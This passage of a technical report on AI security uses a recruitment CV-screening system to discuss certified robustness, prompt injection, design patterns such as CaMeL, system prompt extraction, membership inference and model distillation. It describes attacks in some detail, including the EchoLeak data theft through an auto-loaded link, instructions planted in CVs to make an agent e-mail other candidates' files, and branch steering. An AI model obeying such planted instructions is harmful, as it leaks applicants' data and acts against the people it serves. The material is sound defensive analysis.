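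Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) raised these figures to 74% and 64% in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so either figure could easily be off by nine points, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance alone.

The computation required is also falling, in exchange for a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) cuts the work from 2,000 model runs per image to 51. Its method limits how often, on average, the program approves an answer that an attacker has changed, with a limit of 5% in the ImageNet test. A limit on the average across all applicants may not hold for weak applicants, who have the most reason to cheat.

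Even the full certificate leaves several things open:

- The answer may be wrong. The certificate shows only that small changes will not alter it.
- It applies to one way of measuring change. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* describes earlier methods (2026) for certifying other kinds of change, but developers must define the permitted changes in advance.
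- It can be mistaken, because it relies on sampling. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% but considers even that too high for security-critical uses.
- An attacker can craft an input that splits the vote almost evenly, so that the program declines to answer.
- It covers only the version that takes a vote. A company that certifies this version and then deploys the faster original has no guarantee.

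### Certificates for text

Adding numerical noise to a word does not produce another word, so smoothing for text changes the words themselves. *CluCERT* (2025) hides random words and replaces them with similar ones, which protects against changes to a few words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random tokens instead. Its certificate covers changes up to a certain edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

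Huang and colleagues report that their method increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 500 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only about four or five extra edits, because a single substitution can produce 25 million different texts.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of meaning, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a stand-in. Adding "not" before "qualified as a nurse" is one edit and should change the score, but a certificate for five edits would treat it as an attack to resist. The same certificate would offer no protection against rewriting the whole CV in livelier language, which might take 300 edits and should leave the score unchanged.

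### Detection, preprocessing, people and query limits

Attempts to detect crafted inputs, rather than make the classifier itself more robust, have a poor record. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested ten detectors and defeated all of them with attacks designed to fool both the detector and the classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gives a mathematical reason. With enough computing power, a detector that reliably catches changes up to a certain size could be turned into a classifier that resists changes half that size. A detector that seems far better than the best robust classifiers has therefore probably not been tested against a strong enough attack.

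Detection can also harm honest applicants. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, attacked language models that sorted CVs into three levels of suitability. The attacks used planted instructions, hidden keywords and invented experience, and some types succeeded more than 80% of the time. Training a model to recognise foreign instructions reduced attacks by 15.4% but raised false rejections by 10.4%. These were language models, so a separately trained classifier may behave differently.

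Preprocessing cleans the input before it reaches the classifier, and it works better if the developer also trains the classifier on cleaned inputs. In the CIFAR-10 results that Hedayatnia and colleagues compare, a noise remover in front of a ready-made classifier gave 45.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Training the classifier on the noise remover's worst mistakes raised this to 62.8%.

Sending doubtful cases to a person is safer than guessing, but it takes time. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, Cohen and colleagues' program declined to answer 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies of each picture and 1% with 10,000. At similar rates, a recruitment campaign with 10,000 applicants would leave recruiters with between 100 and 1,200 CVs to read, which would take about 3 to 40 hours at two minutes each. In an ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, full smoothing failed to certify about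 30% of pictures even at a small radius. At that rate, requiring a certificate for every score would leave recruiters with about 100 hours of reading.

The evidence for limiting repeated queries is indirect. The attacks in these benchmarks improve an input step by step, and someone without the weights has to find each step by trial and error. If 1% of rewordings would lift a weak CV above the classifier's threshold, cutting a candidate from 500 attempts to 5 lowers the chance of finding one from over 99% to about 5%. Hiding exact scores also helps, because the candidate can no longer tell whether a small edit raised the score. Neither measure stops someone who practises on a copy of the classifier.

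### Choosing defences for the CV classifier

The recruitment company should start with the easiest measures. It can stop showing scores to candidates and limit uploads. It can also turn each CV into an image and read the text back from it, so that the classifier receives only what a recruiter could see. This removes keywords written in white on a white background. Since text recognition makes mistakes, the company should process the training CVs in the same way.

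Visible rewording needs a different defence. The company could use a language model to reword several thousand old CVs without adding any facts, then select the versions that change the score most and train the classifier to score them like the originals. This is adversarial training with rewordings in place of pixel changes. A recruiter should check a sample, because some rewordings will have altered the candidate's qualifications, much as some attacked images no longer match their labels.

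Whether to release the retrained classifier depends on how much accuracy it loses. If it misjudges an extra 4% of honest applicants in a campaign of 10,000, that is about 400 people, while only 50 applicants may be trying to manipulate their scores. The defence would then do more harm than the attack. If the loss is 0.2%, or about 20 people, releasing it looks much better, especially if a successful trick could spread online. The company has to measure the loss on its own CVs, because it can't be determined from the image benchmarks.

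A formal certificate is probably not worth having here. The method of Huang and colleagues runs the model 5,000 times per text. At a hundredth of a second per run, 10,000 CVs would take about 139 hours of computing, and the guarantee would cover only a few edits. Under Principle 3 of the draft, the company could explain in its technical documentation why it chose something else.

A simpler version of the same idea would take about half an hour. The company could score 20 copies of each CV, each with a random tenth of its words removed. If some copies score above 60 and others below, a recruiter reads the CV without seeing a score. This would probably catch a CV whose high score depends on two or three phrases. It would also flag honest borderline candidates, for whom a human reading is useful anyway. It could miss a candidate who spreads the helpful wording throughout the CV.

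When recruiters find a gamed CV, they should set its score aside and look for others with similar wording. The company can then add the trick to its next round of training and keep the upload cap in place in the meantime.

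## Architecture for language models and agents

If manipulated, the recruitment classifier can only return a wrong score, but the language model can search other people's applications and send e-mail. Nobody has found a reliable way to stop such a model from following instructions in a CV. The company therefore has to build the rest of the system so that a manipulated model can do little harm.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

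Prompt injection works because the model reads the company's instructions and a candidate's CV as a single sequence of tokens. In a direct injection, a recruiter might tell the model to ignore its system prompt and list another employer's applicants. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in a stored CV and reaches the model when someone else asks a question that retrieves it.

The two attacks give the attacker different access rights. The recruiter has only their own rights, provided that the search service enforces them instead of leaving this to the model. A stranger who plants an instruction in a CV has no account, but the model processes the CV on a recruiter's behalf, so the stranger can use that recruiter's access to the files and the e-mail tool.

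When the model's reply contains a request to send an e-mail, the orchestrator can't determine whether the recruiter's question or a line in a CV prompted it. Many agents also feed the result of each action back to the model, so one planted instruction can affect every later step.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one e-mail. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their e-mail and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The e-mail contained instructions to the model. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the e-mail along with internal documents and write confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then loaded that address without a click, which sent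 the details to the attacker.

Microsoft already had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a rule that let the software load content only from approved domains. The researchers found a gap in each. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

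Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in real use. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", considered it a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He blames what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Theft of this kind needs all three, so a designer can prevent it by removing any one.

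The recruitment system has all three. It also gives an attacker an easier route than Copilot did, because it can send e-mail by itself and Copilot could not.

### Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Microsoft now advises organisations to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that limit the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives a more precise rule: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The rule also covers the model's answers, since an answer can leak data through a link or carry instructions to another model.

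Least privilege means giving each component only the access its job requires. The recruitment model should never have more access than the recruiter it is working for. The search service should take the employer's identity from the recruiter's login, not from the model, because a planted instruction could make the model fill in a different employer's name. Tools can also be restricted, since a tool that sends one of five standard letters to an applicant is much less useful to an attacker than one that sends any text to any address.

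A designer can also assign reading and action to separate model calls, so that the call that reads CVs has no tools. Most of the design patterns below do this in some form.

Human confirmation works only if people read what they approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that even careful reviewers can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Ordinary software should therefore build the confirmation screen from the actual message, including its recipient and attachments, and not from the model's description of it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest saving the strictest approval for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the organisation. Recruiters would then see fewer requests and might read them more carefully.

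Sandboxing means running a program in an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. The program that extracts text from uploaded CVs is a good candidate because it opens files from strangers. But if a sandboxed program is allowed to send e-mail, the sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of e-mail.

The company also has to restrict outbound channels, including less obvious ones. In EchoLeak, the software leaked data by loading a web address contained in an answer. The recruitment system should show answers as plain text, load no outside images and limit whom it can e-mail.

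Safe failure means that the system blocks a request when a check fails or is unavailable. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), the system answers a blocked request with a standard message that may suggest a safe alternative, such as saving a draft. The fixed wording prevents the message from revealing the data that the check protects.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably secure a general-purpose agent built on current language models. They argue that developers can secure agents for particular jobs by giving up some flexibility, and describe six ways to do so.

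The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and doesn't receive the result. A recruiter who asks for Tuesday's applicants gets the list, and no CV reaches the model. Instructions in the CVs therefore have no effect, but the model can't summarise the CVs either.

With plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of actions before it sees any results. If the recruiter asks only for a summary, the plan contains no e-mail, and text in a CV cannot add one. If the recruiter asks the system to e-mail the summary to a colleague, text in the CV can still change the e-mail's content. The agent also cannot change its next step in response to a result.

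In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number or yes/no. A second step combines the answers. If the documents are CVs, for example, a dishonest CV can misrepresent its own candidate but can't change how the system reads the others. However, the system can compare candidates only on points that fit the restricted format.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. The privileged model never reads that text or the quarantined model's output. It refers to the output by a label, such as "summary 1", and ordinary software inserts the actual text when needed. The privileged model therefore can't react to a document's contents, and the quarantined model can still produce a false summary.

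In code-then-execute, the model writes a short program instead of a list of actions. A program can handle more complicated jobs, but the model has to anticipate them before it sees any data. As with a fixed plan, a malicious document can still alter the content of an e-mail that the program sends.

The last pattern, context minimisation, deals with instructions in the user's own message. The system turns the recruiter's question into a database search, deletes the question, and has the model answer from the results alone. The answer may miss details of the question that the search left out. Instructions in the retrieved documents still reach the model, so this pattern needs to be combined with another.

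Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, as in the CV-screening assistant that is one of their ten case studies. The assistant uses map-reduce to rank candidates. For summaries, a privileged model writes a sentence with blanks, such as "has ___ years of experience", and isolated model calls fill them in. These summaries are stiff, and a candidate can still trick the call that reads their CV into reporting too many years of experience.

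### CaMeL, step by step

The dual LLM pattern has a weakness that matters for e-mail, because an attacker can still influence who receives a message. For example, a recruiter might ask the system to send Ana's summary to the hiring manager named in her file. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the file. If Ana has hidden an instruction there, the quarantined model may return an address she chose.

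*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between control flow and data flow. Control flow is which actions happen, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the information that goes into those actions. The dual LLM pattern protects control flow but not data flow.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), was built to protect both. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For the request about Ana, the steps would be:

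1. The privileged model sees only the recruiter's request. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python that fetches the file, asks the quarantined model for a summary and an address, and sends the e-mail.
2. This program fixes the control flow. Nothing in Ana's file can add a step, because the privileged model never reads the file.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from another inherits its label, so the interpreter knows that the address came from a candidate's file.
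4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy allows only recipients from the employer's directory, the interpreter blocks the e-mail or asks the recruiter to approve it.

The protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack, but somebody has to write good policies and keep them up to date. If a policy is too strict, recruiters will have to approve so many e-mails that they stop reading them. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL also trusts the user's request. If a recruiter pastes part of a CV into the question box, the candidate's words reach the privileged model after all.

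### How well CaMeL works

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) reran CaMeL with four newer models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4) on AgentDojo's 21 workplace chat tasks and compared it with their own system, ELBA.

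In ELBA, the agent writes programs in Haskell, a language whose type checker can reject forbidden actions before a program runs. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets an agent read some data and then decide what to do next. Once the agent has read untrusted data, its permissions fall to the level of that data's source.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 21 | Successful attacks, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
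| CaMeL with policies | 4 to 6 | 0 |
| CaMeL without policies | 13 to 17 | 0 |
| ELBA with policies | 8 to 10 | 0 |
| ELBA without policies | 14 to 18 | 0 |

The ranges cover the four models. CaMeL without policies still separates planning from reading, so most of its lost usefulness here comes from the policies. This favours a product with a narrow purpose, because the recruitment company can write a few policies for one e-mail tool instead of general rules for every kind of workplace message.

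The column of zeros is weak evidence for the policies, since the attacks failed without them too. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a harsher test of ELBA, in which they forced any part of the agent that read a planted instruction to carry it out. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model. When the policies were in place, none succeeded in 735 attempts per model, and the agents still completed 40% to 48% of their tasks. This result is more useful to a designer than the first because it shows how well the policies work after the model has failed.

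*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with the older model GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo, but in a separate test on compiling bibliographies, ELBA used far fewer tokens than an ordinary agent with a search tool.

### Other designs from 2026

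Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw protects data as well as actions. The model receives a reference number and a short summary instead of the file itself. To send the file, the model proposes a complete request, which a policy engine approves or rejects. A separate program then checks that the request has not changed since approval, fetches the file and sends it.

In AgentDojo tests with the older GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.6% (four of 629). The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that an overly coarse policy can still approve a message to the wrong person.

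Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because a planner that can't see the screen has to guess what will appear there. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program with branches for many possible situations. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake button or pop-up to push the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan, an attack the researchers call branch steering.

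Two studies from October 2026 extend this work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) requires the outcome to stay within what the user authorised, even when untrusted data determines which branch the agent takes. *Secure-CUA* (2026) reports that, over 6,000 runs on the web-task benchmark WebArena, its agent performed almost as well as an undefended one and far better than CaMeL's version for computer use.

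Branch steering can affect the recruitment system even though the system doesn't operate a screen. When a plan includes the step "if the candidate meets the requirements, send an invitation", the content of the CV determines which branch the system follows.

### Filters and trained resistance

A company can also filter out injected instructions or use a model trained to ignore them. Both are much easier to add to an existing product than a new architecture.

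Training has clearly helped models resist attacks. The four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted every ordinary AgentDojo attack, even in ELBA without policies, where little else would have stopped them from sending an e-mail or message. But those attacks are fixed and public, and a real attacker can adapt. Zhou and colleagues cite OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, which consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. Measuring resistance properly requires such adaptive attacks.

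Filters have a weaker record. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that some injections evade standard detectors more than 90% of the time. Willison calls even a 99% detection rate "a failing grade" in application security. Attackers look for whatever a filter misses, so even a much better filter would leave a problem.

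Filters and training can still stop some attacks that architecture can't. When a recruiter asks for a summary of a CV, the CV has to influence the summary, so rules about tools won't stop a hidden instruction in the CV from making the summary flattering. A filter might catch that instruction. For this reason, Microsoft (2025) combines prevention and detection with user consent and fixed blocks on known ways of sending data out.

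The recruitment company could scan each CV once, when it arrives, and send suspicious ones to a recruiter. It shouldn't reject them automatically, because a security specialist may have good reason to mention prompt injection in a CV.

### Redesigning the recruitment agent

The company should first ask whether employers need the e-mail tool. If recruiters rarely use it, removing it is the cheapest and most reliable defence. Suppose, however, that employers insist on keeping it.

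The redesign combines the dual LLM and map-reduce patterns. The orchestrator puts the recruiter's question in a planning call and the CVs in separate reading calls. Both kinds of call can use the same supplier's model, because the separation depends on each call's prompt and available tools.

| Data flow | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's question | Goes into one prompt with CVs and past applications | Goes to a planning call that sees no candidate's text |
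| Search of past applications | A filter separates employers in a shared store | The search service opens only the store that belongs to the recruiter's employer |
| CVs and past applications | Go to a model that can request e-mails | Each goes to its own reading call, which has no tools |
| Results of reading | The model uses them to decide what to do | Numbers and choices from fixed lists go to the orchestrator; summaries go only to the recruiter's screen |
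| E-mail | The orchestrator sends it at once | The orchestrator drafts it, software checks it, and the recruiter approves it |
| Failed check | No check exists | The draft stays unsent and the recruiter sees a standard message |

Suppose a recruiter types "invite the three most experienced applicants for Tuesday". The planning call writes a plan to fetch the applications, get the years of experience from each, sort the applicants by experience and draft three standard invitations. The orchestrator carries out the plan. The recruiter checks the names and addresses and presses send. The e-mail service then sends exactly the messages on the screen.

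Suppose one application contains an instruction to e-mail other candidates' files to a stranger. The reading call that processes it has access to only that application and no tools. Its reply might contain an e-mail request, but the orchestrator accepts only a number and discards anything else. If a programming mistake let the request through, the e-mail service would still block candidates' files from being sent outside the employer's organisation.

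A candidate can still exaggerate, for example with a hidden instruction that might turn 5 years of experience into 15 and secure one of the three invitations. To make this easier to spot, the screen can show the passage of the CV that supports each number. The directors accepted the risk of flattering summaries on the condition that recruiters read the CV before inviting anyone, and that condition applies here too.

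The candidate also supplies the address on the invitation. Someone who applies in another person's name would receive that person's invitation, so the standard letter should contain nothing confidential.

Recruiters lose some convenience because they can no longer ask the system to answer a candidate's questions, which would require the planner to react to the candidate's text. Open-ended comparisons, such as which two applicants would work well together, don't fit into numbers and fixed lists. The system also needs a reading call for every CV, although it can make these calls at upload and store the results.

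A recruiter who has to approve 60 identical invitations one at a time will soon click without looking. The company could let recruiters approve standard letters in a batch, with all the recipients on one screen, and require separate approval for any e-mail with an attachment or free text.

### Does clause 10.6 cover enough?

prEN 18282 has about one page on generative models, in clause 10.6, and about eleven on the five classes of attack named in the AI Act. In the English edition that DIN sells, clauses 10.6 and 11 start on the same page, so clause 10.6 must be less than a page long. CEN-CENELEC do not mention agents or tools in any heading of the draft.

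The general clauses are arguably enough. The draft's definitions of data poisoning and model evasion are broad enough to cover an instruction in a stored application, and its definition of confidentiality attacks includes the extraction of system prompts. The five goals also suit the redesigned agent. Keeping CVs away from the planner prevents an attack, and scanning uploads can detect one. If an attack succeeds, the company can respond by suspending the e-mail tool and resolve it by deleting the application and closing the gap. Requiring approval of each e-mail limits the consequences, so it is a control in the draft's narrow sense.

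General wording may also last longer. CaMeL appeared in 2025 and had several successors by October 2026. If the draft had required CaMeL's approach in detail, providers might soon have had to justify using something better.

A provider can follow the general clauses and still miss the main point, which weakens this case. A provider that treats prompt injection as a kind of model evasion might add a filter and some extra training, record them under "detect" and "prevent", and leave the e-mail tool unrestricted. The draft's scope makes this easier because limits on who can use a tool look like access management, which a provider could regard as conventional cybersecurity and therefore outside the standard. CEN-CENELEC may deal with this in the text of clause 10.6 or in the examples of measures in Annex A, but nothing in the headings indicates that it does.

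The general clauses therefore probably suffice for a provider that already understands agents, but they may not make a careless provider restrict its tools. A short requirement would fix this without prescribing a technique. The provider would have to list every action that the model can trigger and show what prevents untrusted text from triggering it. The recruitment company can write that list now. Article 15(5) requires measures appropriate to the risks, and the company would struggle to justify an e-mail tool that any applicant could operate.

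## Confidentiality attacks and model flaws

An attacker can sometimes learn a system's secrets by using it normally and studying its answers. Clause 10.4 of prEN 18282 covers such confidentiality attacks in two to three pages, and clause 10.5 covers "model flaws" in less than two. Both clauses use the draft's usual five goals. Only their headings are public.

CEN-CENELEC note that confidentiality attacks exploit a system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces. Someone who copies the weights from a badly configured server therefore probably falls outside clause 10.4, as a matter for conventional cybersecurity. The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker learns:

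| Attack | What the attacker learns | Example in the recruitment system |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | An employer finds out that an employee has been applying elsewhere |
| Model inversion, or extraction of memorised text | The training data itself | Someone reconstructs part of an old CV |
| Model extraction, or distillation | How to imitate the model | A rival trains a copy on the classifier's scores |
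| System prompt extraction | The provider's hidden instructions | A recruiter reads the rules for writing summaries |

NIST (2025) also lists property inference, which reveals facts about the training data as a whole, such as the share of applicants who got an interview.

### Membership inference

A model usually fits its training records slightly better than similar records outside the training set. In a strong membership inference attack, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record in question and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

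Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well an attack can tell whether a record was in a model's training data, as reported in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters that saw their training data once. When the researchers trained one model with two passes over half the data, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

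This is a problem for the recruitment company, because developers often make several passes over a small dataset when they fine-tune. The attack in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) identified 12.42% of the records used to fine-tune a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, while wrongly flagging 1% of other records.

Suppose an employer runs an equally accurate attack on 1,000 employees, of whom 50 have CVs in the training data. It should expect to flag about 6 of the 50 and about 10 of the other 950. A flagged employee would have about a 40% chance of being in the data, compared with 5% for a randomly chosen employee. The employer might treat a flag as proof, which would also harm the 10 who never applied anywhere. The classifier shows only a score, which reveals less than the word probabilities used in the study, so a real attack might be less accurate.

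### Memorised text

Large language models can reproduce some of their training data almost word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, asked four commercial models to continue the opening of a book. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. In most of their experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, they recovered 10% or less. These models are now several generations old, and a famous novel is an extreme case because it is quoted so widely on the web.

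Checks for exact copies can miss memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports one passage for which the measured chance of an exact copy was zero, but the chance of a copy with up to five edits was about 86%. A filter that blocks only exact copies of CVs would let through a copy with one comma changed.

Safety training may also hide memorised text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on some of an author's books can make them recite other books.

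The recruitment classifier can't reproduce a CV because it returns only a number. The supplier did not train its language model on the company's CVs, so that model can't reproduce them from its training data either. The risk of leaking CVs would rise sharply if the company fine-tuned a language model on old applications to improve its summaries. Retrieval is safer for this purpose because the company can check who may see each document and delete it later.

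A company that finds no recited training text in its model's output should still test for membership inference, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a record and how easily they could detect that it was in the training data.

### System prompts

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tries different ways of asking a model for its system prompt and learns which ones work. It succeeded on all 41 commercial models they tested, with up to 20 attempts per model. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers, so a model that kept inventing the same false prompt would also count. In one case where they could compare the extracted prompt with the original, though, the two were very similar.

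Telling a model not to reveal its prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%, while describing the attacks in the prompt reduced it by 18.4%. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that a similar instruction weakened attacks, but none of those attacks was designed to get past a defence. Such an instruction may therefore stop a curious user but not a determined attacker.

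The recruitment company should write its system prompt assuming that a competitor will read it. The prompt should leave out passwords and also the access rules, which the redesigned search service enforces.

### Model extraction

An attacker can copy a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls the practice adversarial distillation when it is done covertly, often in breach of the developer's terms of use. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" is a better name, because "distillation" originally meant training a model to match another model's probabilities.

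A few thousand answers from one AI model can be useful for training another. According to a Reuters review of Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models.

Such a dataset transfers only selected skills from the original model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mostly provide a starting point. The larger gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks whose answers a program can check. The recruitment classifier is probably much easier to copy than a large language model, because a rival only has to imitate one kind of score.

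### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only widely used defence that puts a mathematical limit on membership inference. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training procedure that makes random choices, D and D′ two datasets that differ in a single CV, and S any set of models that training could produce. The procedure is differentially private if this always holds, including when D and D′ swap places:

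P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Adding or removing one CV can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

The usual method adds noise during training:

1. For each CV in a batch, the program computes the change to the weights that would fit that CV better.
2. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no CV has much influence.
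3. It adds the changes together and adds random noise in proportion to that fixed size.
4. It updates the weights with the noisy total and keeps account of the privacy lost over all the updates.

The noise can hide the contribution of one CV, while a pattern shared by thousands of CVs still comes through.

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a certain CV was in the training data. If the CV was there, the probability of this conclusion is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

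true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. With ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the attacker's "no" answers gives a slightly better limit of 1 − 0.99 ÷ 2,981, or 99.97%. The table leaves out δ, which is normally negligible.

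| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, the employer with 1,000 employees would correctly flag at most one or two of the 50, along with about 10 others. A flagged employee would have at most a 13% chance of being in the data. Real attacks are usually much less accurate than the limit allows, so a model trained with ε = 8 may still resist them in practice, but the company could not use the guarantee to show that it does.

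The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a candidate sent the same CV to four employers, a guarantee of ε = 1 per CV becomes about ε = 4 for that person, and the limit rises from 2.7% to about 55%. The company should therefore group applications by person before training.

### The cost in quality

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes Google's language model of the same name, which has 1 billion parameters and was trained with differential privacy throughout, with ε at most 2. The developers tested about a million training samples and found no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some.

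| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 |
| Social reasoning (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 |

VaultGemma uses an older design than Gemma 3, so privacy does not explain the whole gap. Its developers say it performs on par with ordinary models from about five years earlier. The large loss in factual recall makes sense because rare facts appear in few documents, and the noise hides such information. Such a model may also invent more facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines this trade-off.

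VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens and counts repeated sequences separately. A long document, or one that appears several times, has weaker protection.

The recruitment company could apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, because the CVs enter at that stage. This would not protect anything the base model had already memorised. The company would also have to check which applicants get less accurate scores. These may include applicants with unusual careers, because noise that hides individual CVs can also hide patterns that only a few CVs share. If the loss of accuracy is too large at ε = 1 or 2, the company should be wary of raising ε to 8 and still describing the classifier as private.

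### Less data and less output

Data that never enters training can't leak from the model. The classifier doesn't need names, addresses or dates of birth, and very old applications may add little. Removing duplicates and making fewer passes over the data should also help, as the experiment by Hayes and colleagues suggests. These steps cost little, so the company should take them before it considers differential privacy.

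Limiting a model's output reduces what each query reveals. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, while a choice of three bands carries at most 1.6. Someone copying the classifier would probably need more queries to learn as much from the bands. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers of reasoning models typically hide the model's full reasoning from users, partly because the reasoning is valuable training data.

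The company has already decided to hide scores from candidates, but employers pay to see them. One hiring campaign with 10,000 applicants gives an employer half of the 20,000 scores that a rival was assumed to need. A rival could sign up as a customer, and a query limit strict enough to stop it would also stop real employers. Checking customers' identities and forbidding copying in the contract may help more than a query limit.

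### What query limits can do

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (2026) describes millions of requests since late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies got around query limits by spreading their requests over many providers and resellers and switching routes automatically when a provider blocked one.

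China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry's reply did not address the claims about individual companies.

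The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both were released later. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

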